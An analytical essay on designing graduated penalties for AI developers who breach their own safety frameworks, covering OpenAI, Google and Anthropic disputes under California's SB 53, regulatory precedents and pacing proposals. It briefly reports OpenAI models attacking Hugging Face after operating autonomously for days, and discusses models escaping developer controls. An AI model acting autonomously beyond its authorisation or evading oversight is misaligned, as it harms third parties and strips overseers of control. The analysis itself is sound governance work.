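| 10 + 90x for any breach | 100 | 190 | 100 |

The all-or-nothing penalty does worst, since every slice falls below the threshold. But a graduated penalty can also fail badly. If a breach of size x carries a penalty of 100x², splitting a full breach (x = 1) into ten equal parts brings a penalty of 1 for each part, which reduces the total from 100 to 10. Splitting it into a hundred parts reduces the total to 1. If p(x) is the penalty for a breach of size x, splitting a full breach into n equal parts lowers the total penalty whenever n × p(1/n) is less than p(1).

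This is a problem for anyone who wants penalties to rise faster than severity because harm does. Sometimes the low total penalty for several small breaches is right, since ten minor gaps in ten unrelated models may do much less damage than one large gap. But it is too low when the breaches combine, for example when each one removes a tenth of the safeguards on the same model.

A fixed penalty for every breach discourages developers from weakening a commitment in small steps. But it penalizes a developer with ten honest lapses almost twice as much as one that abandons its commitment in one go, and it gives a developer that intends to cut corners a reason to do so all at once.

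Charging on the running total avoids both problems. If a developer's earlier breaches add up to X, a new breach of size x costs

p(X + x) − p(X).

Under the 100x² penalty, the first slice adds 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the tenth 19, and all ten add up to 100. The total is the same however the slices are cut, because each addition starts where the last one ended. Under the step penalty, the second slice takes the total to 0.2 and triggers the full penalty of 100. The remaining eight add nothing, so even with a running total, the step penalty provides no marginal deterrence past its threshold.

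Slicing may also make a developer easier to catch. If a regulator has a 20% chance of finding each slice, and the chances are independent, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If that discovery leads it to the rest, the expected penalty on the running total is 89, compared with 20 for a single breach that also has a 20% chance of being found. But small breaches are usually harder to spot. If the chance of finding each slice is 2%, the expected penalty falls to 18.

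Breaches also have to drop out of the total eventually, or a company would still be penalized for the lapses of managers who left years ago. If the total resets every January, a developer can split a breach evenly between December and January, and under 100x² it pays 50 instead of 100. A rolling period, in which each breach expires after, say, two years, makes this harder to time.

A regulator could reasonably treat a developer's small breaches the way OpenAI already treats risky activity by its customers, by adding them up over time. The system card for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's February 2026 coding model, describes tracking each account's "aggregate risk over time" through a system of strikes, with responses that range from a warning to a ban. OpenAI had concluded that serious hacking is best assessed as a campaign rather than action by action. It also listed, as an under-studied risk,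 that a user might split a complex attack into small requests that each look harmless.

### Three words in a table

A running total can't help if the parties disagree about whether there was a breach. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity, and the dispute over whether its missing safeguards against misalignment were a breach is about how to read the words "in conjunction with".

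OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the risk at each capability level beside the required safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The reason given in the risk column is that this capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), might let a model get past OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI treated long-range autonomy as a condition for requiring the safeguards as well.

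In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

OpenAI's reading has some merit, because the safeguard is meant to address a risk that, according to the framework, requires both abilities. Ten months before the dispute, an outside commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, took the stricter view of what High cybersecurity would trigger, but qualified it with "probably".

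The rest of the framework, however, supports the critics' reading. A second table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any category. If OpenAI is right, the separate line about cybersecurity adds almost nothing to that requirement. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a safeguards report, but it used the argument to explain why no report was due. Such a report would have been hard to write without robust tests for long-range autonomy, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that its internal monitoring wasn't adequate for one.

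The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the original complaint and argued that SB 53 had turned the framework into a legal obligation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that OpenAI had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may well be sincere about what it meant, but the timing is still a problem. It published its interpretation together with the model that benefited from it, so nobody outside the company could contest the new reading before the model was released.

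The question arose again in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after reportedly operating on their own for days. That looks like long-range autonomy, so the safeguards now seemed to be required even on OpenAI's reading. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where they were. Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but he saw room for argument because part of it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack might not cover the full range. OpenAI didn't answer whether the models had reached Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

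### Astra's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three more releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three risk tiers for each except harmful manipulation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, none of the three models' system cards assigned a tier in any category.

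OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

The text gives OpenAI a fair defence. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes its whole approach to manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory. It also doesn't clearly promise to publish the tier it gives a model. But it states without qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which would be hard to do if nobody had assigned them.

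The missing tier for cyber offence hardly matters, because OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical in almost the same words as Tier 3. Any reader can work out the tier from that. The missing tier for loss of control matters more. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, although its section on AI self-improvement covers part of it, and OpenAI's agents had demonstrated the danger of losing control in July. If a regulator found a breach, a graduated penalty could treat the first omission as trivial and the second as serious.

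### Google's new score and old evaluation

Google's case is about what counts as a new model. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

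A Google spokesperson told Gallagher that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the company said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the newer model, and that users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the older model's evaluation.

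The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is a little unfair, because Deep Think uses more computing power for each answer. But the score also nearly doubled from the earlier Deep Think's 45.1%, and it is hard to see how that isn't a "material increase in performance". If Google ran the extra evaluations before launch, the remaining failure is publishing them a week late, which is a small breach. Relying entirely on the old evaluations would be a much larger breach. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so they can't put a value on x.

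All three complaints come from the same watchdog, whose job is to find violations, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of them. Regardless of who was right, the company in each case interpreted its own promise, and did so at or after the release.

### Rewriting the promise

Amending a commitment is the most open way to weaken it, and there are often good reasons to do so. An amendment can also make later reinterpretations easier. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main categories. In April 2025 the company moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough. The decision was defensible, but it left long-range autonomy without a formal threshold, and ten months later OpenAI made a safeguard depend on that ability.

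The April 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion risks, which OpenAI said society as a whole had to address. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, agreed about many of these risks but argued that no society-wide response could handle the most extreme ones.

Some commitments include terms for weakening them later. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than that developer and judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a model with safeguards rated 6, so OpenAI drops to 7. Another rival then releases a model with safeguards rated 4, and OpenAI drops to 5. Each drop might meet the conditions even if a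 single drop from 8 to 5 would not.

For Critical models, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. This promise has a different weakness, because the company could end the halt by writing the standard. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reported that it had also paused some of its frontier training. Two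 weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, and the company released the model within days.

OpenAI paused work, took on a significant cost and classified its own model at the highest level, which doesn't look like simple backsliding. Later that month it also held back a newer Astra model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. But OpenAI itself decided that the earlier model had crossed the line, wrote the rules for crossing it and judged that it had met those rules, all in about three weeks. That left outsiders very little time to check whether OpenAI based the new standard on the danger or on what it could have ready.

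### When penalties shrink the promise

A developer that writes its own safety commitments can respond to heavier penalties by promising less.

Suppose a developer chooses the strength of its promise, m, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a full set of demanding safeguards). Its customers' trust is worth 40m million dollars. Stronger promises are harder to keep, so the chance that it fails and a regulator establishes the breach is 0.4m². If the penalty is F million dollars, the developer picks the m that maximises

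40m − 0.4m²F,

which is m = 50/F. With a penalty of $50 million, it makes the full promise. At $100 million it promises half as much, and at $200 million a quarter.

A real developer could also try harder to keep its word, which the example leaves out. A graduated penalty should discourage ambitious promises less than an all-or-nothing one, because a developer that narrowly misses an ambitious target receives only a small penalty. With all-or-nothing consequences, any miss beyond the threshold brings the full penalty, so a developer's safest course is to promise only what it is certain to achieve.

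Anthropic may have acted on this logic. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, outside the legal duty to comply with a published framework. (A false statement about catastrophic risk could still break the law, wherever it appeared.)

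The size of the fine can't explain much of this, since $1 million is trivial for Anthropic. The company's lawyers may have worried more about lawsuits and bad press, or may have wanted a stable legal text alongside a policy that changes every few months. OpenAI also has two documents, but its legal document repeats the voluntary one's cybersecurity and biological thresholds nearly verbatim. xAI put its numerical limit on dishonesty into its SB 53 framework, though it removed the limit six months later. So the law doesn't always lead companies to promise little, and nobody has measured the effect of heavier fines on what they promise.

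Political scientists have had a similar argument about whether treaties need enforcement. Governments comply with most of their treaties even though few carry serious penalties, and some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in a 1996 article that many treaties are shallow, meaning they require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. If so, a perfect record of compliance may only show that the promise was easy to keep. They argued that a deeper agreement, such as a large cut in tariffs, creates a greater temptation to cheat and so needs a stronger punishment.

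Their argument links deep promises to strong enforcement in treaties, where the partners exchange promises. A government accepts penalties for itself because it wants them to apply to the others. A developer that writes a safety framework alone gets no such promise in return, so the penalty is mostly a disadvantage to it. This difference explains the apparent contradiction between their argument and the example above.

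The same difference matters in the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Two developers race for a large prize. Working safely costs money in each round, while working unsafely costs nothing and is s times as fast. An unsafe winner has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

If the prize is much larger than all other earnings, two unsafe developers do better together than two safe ones when s(1 − r) is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, this is true whenever the risk r is below one third, so in the model, cutting corners at those low risks is good for everyone. Between one third and about 78%, both developers would be better off safe, but competition still pushes them to be unsafe. Above that, they choose safety on their own.

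Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be safe, with a punishment that slows down anyone who breaks the promise. Each developer can commit and comply, commit and cheat, refuse to commit and take risks, or refuse and be safe anyway. A fifth kind commits, complies and punishes cheats, but works unsafely if its rival won't commit. In a simulated population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, those who refuse to commit and take risks dominate when the risk is low. The punishers dominate in the lower part of the middle range of risk, and at higher risks developers work safely without a commitment. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise, suppresses risk-taking even where the model counts it as beneficial. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Some cheats survive when punishment is weak or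 burdensome to carry out.

So sanctions needn't scare developers away from promising, provided that refusing to promise also carries a penalty. In the model, the penalty is that punishers stop being careful around anyone who won't commit. The model doesn't include weaker promises, however. A developer must promise complete safety or nothing, and its partner always sees whether it complied. Disasters also hurt only the developer that caused them, so the model's measure of whether unsafe work is socially beneficial omits harm to everyone else. Including harm to the public would shrink the range of risks at which unsafe work is acceptable, perhaps by a lot.

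### Remedies for each route

No single rule stops small breaches, reinterpretation and amendment.

| Remedy | Many small breaches | Reinterpretation | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Removes the gain from splitting | No effect | No effect |
| Notice period before weakening | No effect | Works if a new reading counts as an amendment | Delays it and exposes it to criticism |
| Ban on weakening near a release | No effect | Works if a new reading counts as an amendment | Blocks it for the model in question |
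| Minimum legal content | Little effect | Leaves less to interpret | Sets a floor |
| A few bright lines | Makes every slice a violation | Leaves little to interpret | Blocks it only if the lines are in law |

SB 53 currently lets a developer publish a change and its reasons up to 30 days after making it, and OpenAI promises to publish material changes "within 30 days of the update". The company could therefore lower a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A legislature could require 60 days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect and let stronger ones apply at once. Some revisions weaken one rule and strengthen another, as Anthropic's did when it dropped the pause and added Risk Reports, so the simplest approach would be to keep each old promise in force until its notice period ends.

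The rule should treat a new interpretation as an amendment whenever it lets the developer do less. OpenAI would then have had to publish its reading of "in conjunction with" 60 days before relying on it. Courts can also read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. Reading safety frameworks this way would remove much of the benefit of vague drafting.

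A ban on weakening commitments in the 90 days before each release would have been almost continuous for OpenAI, which released models in June, July and September 2026. It would make more sense to tie the ban to each model. The commitments in force when a developer starts the final safety tests on a model would apply to its release, and later amendments would apply only to later models. The developer could still add safeguards at any time, as OpenAI needed to for Astra.

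Notice periods and release bans protect only what a developer has already promised, and they could make dilution worse because a cautious company will hesitate to make a promise that is hard to withdraw. Legal minimums for what a framework must contain address this directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't specify the standards or methods a framework must contain. If a framework requires little, an auditor who checks the company against it will probably give the company a pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes standards that could include minimum safety measures. It also recommends letting an agency update the required contents of frameworks, since Congress can take years to amend a law. Gallagher would have an independent expert body write the standards under a regulator's supervision,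 as happens with American accounting rules.

As with SB 53 itself, the objection is that nobody yet knows what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and Singer and colleagues list this decision among the early choices that will shape the law for years.

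This is a good argument against legislating a particular test for biological weapons, but a weak one against requiring a developer to name the tests it ran, the result that would have counted as a failure and the risk level it assigned. A one-line rule requiring every system card to give a risk level in each category, or explain why there isn't one, would have quickly settled most of the Astra dispute.

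Bright lines suit the few acts that an outsider can verify and that nobody should do to any degree, such as publishing the weights of a model with Critical capabilities or releasing one without a safety report. A long list of bright lines would bring back the problems of all-or-nothing penalties, including the temptation to stop just short of each line. The lines also need to be in law. xAI's 50% limit on dishonest answers was clear enough to be hard to reinterpret, but the company replaced it with an overall judgement ten months after publishing it.

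## Penalties that rise in steps to a shutdown

A regulator can start with small fines that it is very likely to impose, raise them if the developer keeps breaking its commitments, and reserve a shutdown for the last step. The early steps make the threat of a shutdown more believable, because a government can justify a shutdown much more easily after four ignored warnings than after a single unexpected violation.

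### Village commons and the enforcement pyramid

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared a pasture, fishery or irrigation system, some of them successfully for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the successful communities tended to have. One was graduated sanctions. Other users, or officials who answered to them, were likely to give people who broke a rule a penalty that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence.

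The first penalty was often small. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass on the common land at the wrong time might settle for cash or a bottle of sake. A villager who kept offending could lose access to the land and eventually be driven out of the village. Ostrom thought the first penalty worked mainly by giving people information. The offender learned the guards were paying attention, and everyone else learned they weren't fools for obeying. She also thought a heavy penalty for a single lapse, perhaps one made in an emergency, could make a usually cooperative person resentful.

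Her evidence comes from case studies, so it can't separate the effect of graduated sanctions from the effects of the other seven features. Villagers could also easily watch each other while they worked, whereas AI developers can't see into each other's data centres.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied a similar idea to companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has six levels: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence, and permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because regulators should do most of their work there. They move up a level when a company refuses to cooperate and come back down when it does.

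Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only power is to close a company will rarely use it, and that companies know this. A regulator with a full range of penalties always has a next step it can defend as reasonable. The threat of closure also gives companies a reason to respond to a polite letter, the mildest step.

They also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. Under California's SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks and can be penalised for breaking them, but nobody has to approve a framework before the developer is held to it.

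The pyramid leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement, and a regulator that is too friendly with the industry can keep using only the mildest measures. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to bring cases themselves. In AI, watchdogs like the Midas Project already make complaints, but they have to work from published documents, and New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits under their new laws.

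### Why a record makes small fines go further

American factories in the 1980s seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were rare and fines were small. Winston Harrington offered an explanation in a 1988 article. If inspectors watch companies more closely after catching them in a violation, a company that is caught loses its good standing as well as paying the fine.

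In an example with invented numbers, a developer can spend $10 million a quarter on proper safety tests or skip them, and the law caps the fine for skipping them at $20 million. If a regulator inspects in 30% of quarters, the fines average at most $6 million a quarter, which is less than the tests cost, so the developer never runs them.

Now the regulator sets up a watch list. A developer that fails an inspection goes on the list and needs eight clean inspections to get off. The regulator inspects developers on the list in 40% of quarters and the others in 10%.

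| | Same rate for everyone | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each quarter | 30% | 10% in good standing, 40% on the list |
| Expected fine for skipping the tests | $6 million | $2 million in good standing, $8 million on the list |
| Share of quarters in which the developer runs the tests | None | Two thirds |
| Average inspections per quarter | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Even on the list, the expected fine of $8 million a quarter is less than the $10 million the tests cost. But a developer that never complies stays on the list and faces that expected fine indefinitely. If it complies while on the list, it eventually gets off and can skip the tests for a while at an expected cost of only $2 million a quarter. It spends an average of 20 quarters on the list and 10 off it, so its average cost is about $7.3 million a quarter. The developer therefore complies two thirds of the time, with the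 same number of inspections and a fine that would otherwise produce no compliance.

The developer in this example still breaks the rules whenever it is in good standing. It also has to be patient, because the scheme fails if it values next quarter's money at less than about 98% of this quarter's. And 20 quarters is five years, which is far too long in AI. A regulator with enough inspectors could get the same effect in about 20 weeks by using weekly periods instead of quarterly ones.

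### Evidence from factories, laboratories and probation

The best estimate of what escalation achieves comes from air pollution. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", and they face more scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modeled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, and fitted the model to records of how plants and regulators behaved. When they simulated a regulator that ignores a plant's history but collects the same total in fines, the damage from pollution rose by 164%.

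That is a very large effect for a change that leaves total fines the same. But it comes from simulating a policy the EPA never tried, and it depends on plant operators looking ahead roughly as the model assumes. People who run power stations and refineries probably do plan ahead, and so do AI developers.

Laboratory experiments have only partly supported the theory. In 2006, Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants broke the rules less when the theory predicted they would, but their behaviour changed less sharply than predicted. In 2004, Jeremy Clark, Lana Friesen and Andrew Muller compared Harrington's scheme with purely random inspections. Random inspections produced the highest compliance, but Harrington's scheme needed fewer inspections. The main advantage of a watch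 list may therefore be that it requires fewer inspections, which matters a lot when few people are qualified to inspect an AI company.

In an experiment by Lisa Anderson, Gregory DeAngelo and colleagues (2017), participants could offend twice, and fines that fell from the first offence to the second deterred them better than fines that rose. This is plausible, because a large first fine matters immediately, while a large second fine matters only to someone who expects to get caught a first time. Starting low is easier to justify when many first breaches are honest mistakes, or when the evidence is weak enough that the regulator will sometimes punish an innocent company. Both seem likely in AI, but the first penalty should still be large enough to discourage a developer from deliberately committing a first breach.

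Graduated penalties have also been tested in probation, where much more is at stake. Ordinary probation in Honolulu was close to an all-or-nothing penalty. Offenders could miss appointments and fail drug tests many times with little response, until an officer asked a judge to revoke their probation and send them to prison, possibly for years. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a programme called HOPE, in which every violation quickly led to a short jail stay, usually a few days, with longer stays for repeated violations.

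Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported the results of a randomised trial with 493 probationers in 2009.

| After one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Failed drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Had probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

These large effects mostly weren't repeated elsewhere. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) ran a larger trial with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and found no significant reduction in arrests overall. Ordinary probation may have been better in those places than in Honolulu, which would leave less room for improvement. Alm's enthusiasm may also have contributed to the Hawaii result. In any case, HOPE changed the speed and certainty of punishment as well as its size, so even the Hawaii result can't be credited to small steps alone. If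 an AI regulator adopted a graduated schedule but took two years over each case, it would copy the least important part of HOPE and leave out the speed.

### How the US nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most fully developed systems of this kind. As of 2025, it used one process to decide how closely to watch each reactor and a separate but linked process for fines.

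First, somebody has to notice a problem. The NRC permanently stations inspectors, normally at least two, at every nuclear power plant. They walk around the plant, read its logs and attend its meetings. The operator also reports performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

The NRC then gives each significant inspection finding a colour. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

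| Colour | Safety significance | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Each boundary is ten times higher than the one before. This is a working version of the severity scale x, and engineers on both sides know how to calculate it. They use models that trace how the failure of one pump or valve could combine with other failures to cause an accident. (Findings about security or emergency planning use other criteria.)

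The NRC uses the colours to place each reactor in one of five columns in a table called the action matrix. The column determines how the NRC treats the reactor.

| Column | What usually puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is green | Carries out routine inspections and leaves the operator to fix problems |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | Inspects the cause of the problem |
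| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result, or several white ones in related areas | Carries out a broader inspection and involves more senior officials |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | One red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist | Examines the whole plant and can issue formal orders |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC loses confidence that the operator can run the plant safely | Does not allow the reactor to operate |

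The NRC issues fines through the linked process. If a green finding involves a violation, the operator can normally record and fix it without paying a fine. The NRC instead rates some violations on a scale from Severity Level IV, the mildest, to Severity Level I. These include deliberate violations, those that caused actual harm, and those that interfered with the NRC's own work, such as giving inspectors false information. The standard fine is 50% of the base amount at Level III, 80% at Level II and 100% at Level I.

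The NRC can then adjust the fine based on whether the operator found the problem itself and whether it fixed it promptly. When the NRC considers both questions, an operator that did both usually pays nothing, one that did only one pays the standard fine, and one that did neither pays double. The NRC is more lenient with a first Level III violation that wasn't deliberate, considering only whether the operator fixed it properly.

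The fines are small compared with a reactor's revenue. The legal maximum in 2025 was roughly $370,000 per violation per day, while a one-gigawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day. The operator therefore has much more to fear from a shutdown, and from extra inspections that take up staff time, than from the fine.

The NRC has rarely, if ever, used the fifth column, but plant operators have reason to take it seriously. In March 1987, before the action matrix existed, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that staff had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

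The system has also failed badly. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year and be inspected for possible cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. A few weeks after it stopped, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC was an experienced regulator with inspectors on site and undisputed power to close the plant, yet its inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

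### What AI oversight doesn't have yet

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's measure of core damage. Nobody can calculate how much the chance of a catastrophe rises when a developer runs only half of its tests for biological weapons, and two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to move a violation from white to red on the NRC's scale.

A regulator could start with cruder measures that people can agree on, such as the number of required tests missed, days without monitoring, and people with access to the model in the meantime. These would miss a lot, but they would at least separate a small breach from a large one, and the regulator could replace them as the science improves.

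AI companies are closer to having permanent inspectors. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has named four independent evaluators for its pre-release testing. But both companies invited their evaluators, whereas NRC inspectors don't need a company's permission to inspect.

The NRC also has the advantage that nobody can run a reactor without its licence. An AI developer in the United States needs no general licence to train or sell a model, so a government that wants to stop a developer has to find a legal power to do it.

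AI also changes faster than nuclear power. Reactors run for decades, and the NRC can take months to settle the colour of a finding. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a regulator that took three months per step could still be deciding on the first warning when the third model came out. An AI regulator would need to make provisional decisions within days and correct them later.

### When the first breach is already a disaster

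The main objection to rising penalties is that they reserve the harshest response for repeat breaches, when the first could already do serious harm. A village can forgive someone who grazes an extra cow on shared pasture, but if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help people build biological weapons, the regulator's warning letter will come too late to prevent the damage.

Serious breaches should start near the top of the scale, even for a first offense. This is already the practice at the NRC, where one red finding can move a reactor directly from the first column to the fourth. The lower steps are for small or ambiguous breaches.

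The starting point should depend on the risk the developer took, whether or not anything went wrong. If a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, its expected harm is $1 billion, even if no damage occurs. Waiting for the harm also wouldn't secure full compensation, since a developer with $20 billion in revenue could never pay for $1 trillion of damage.

This reply is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. The regulator has to recognise in advance which breaches are catastrophic, and some of the worst may look minor at first, as the leak at Davis-Besse did. And no penalty, whichever step it starts at, will stop a developer that is sure it won't get caught or sincerely believes its model is safe. For the few acts that nobody can undo, a government needs the power to check a model before release and hold it back. Such a stop order can be brief and doesn't have to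 wait for proof of guilt, because its purpose is to contain a danger during an investigation.

### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for limiting how fast the most capable AI advances. Both sets of proposals cover the limits more fully than what should happen to a company that breaks them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

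Most of the consequences Amodei describes are at the top of the scale. According to Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026), the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei doesn't define that risk, but he wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) adds that a qualified agency could block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, even if no danger is imminent. Parekh compares the combined powers to a licence to train.

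That would give an AI regulator something close to the NRC's fifth column. Equivalents of the first four are much less developed. Neither Reason nor Parekh describes a penalty for a late risk assessment, a poorly run test or an evaluator who couldn't access the right files. If the agency could respond only by blocking a model, it would probably ignore these lapses, for the reasons Ayres and Braithwaite gave.

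In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they obey the new law. Damages grow with the harm, so liability is a kind of graduated penalty, but it applies only after someone has been hurt. Amodei would also leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

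The November essay goes further than a bill Anthropic was circulating a few weeks earlier. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a release only if the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

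The draft's blocking power is all-or-nothing, and its threshold is so high that a model that might do $900 million of damage would stay on sale. Requiring a judge's approval does protect companies against political abuse, which is a real concern. Reason argues that the Trump administration has already blocked models, including Anthropic's, after a disagreement with the company, and that Amodei's plan would give future governments more power to punish companies they dislike. Milder penalties with published criteria would also offer some protection against abuse, since a government that imposed the harshest penalty for a minor breach would have to explain why it had skipped the milder ones.

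In September, the political scientist David Karpf made a related criticism of Amodei's first essay on the subject, which had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In the new essay, Amodei partly answers him by proposing to give an agency the power to stop a model. Banks, however, also face many smaller penalties short of a shutdown.

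Amodei's speed limit would suit a graduated penalty unusually well because violations could be measured in days. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days and the wait Anthropic has adopted for itself as 14 days. A law could fine a company for each day it skipped, so starting 55 days early would bring a much larger fine than starting five days early. Evaluators would still have to be able to tell what the company was using the model for, because Anthropic's version exempts safety and security work.

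Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its defences against misuse. Both steps are expensive, but Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

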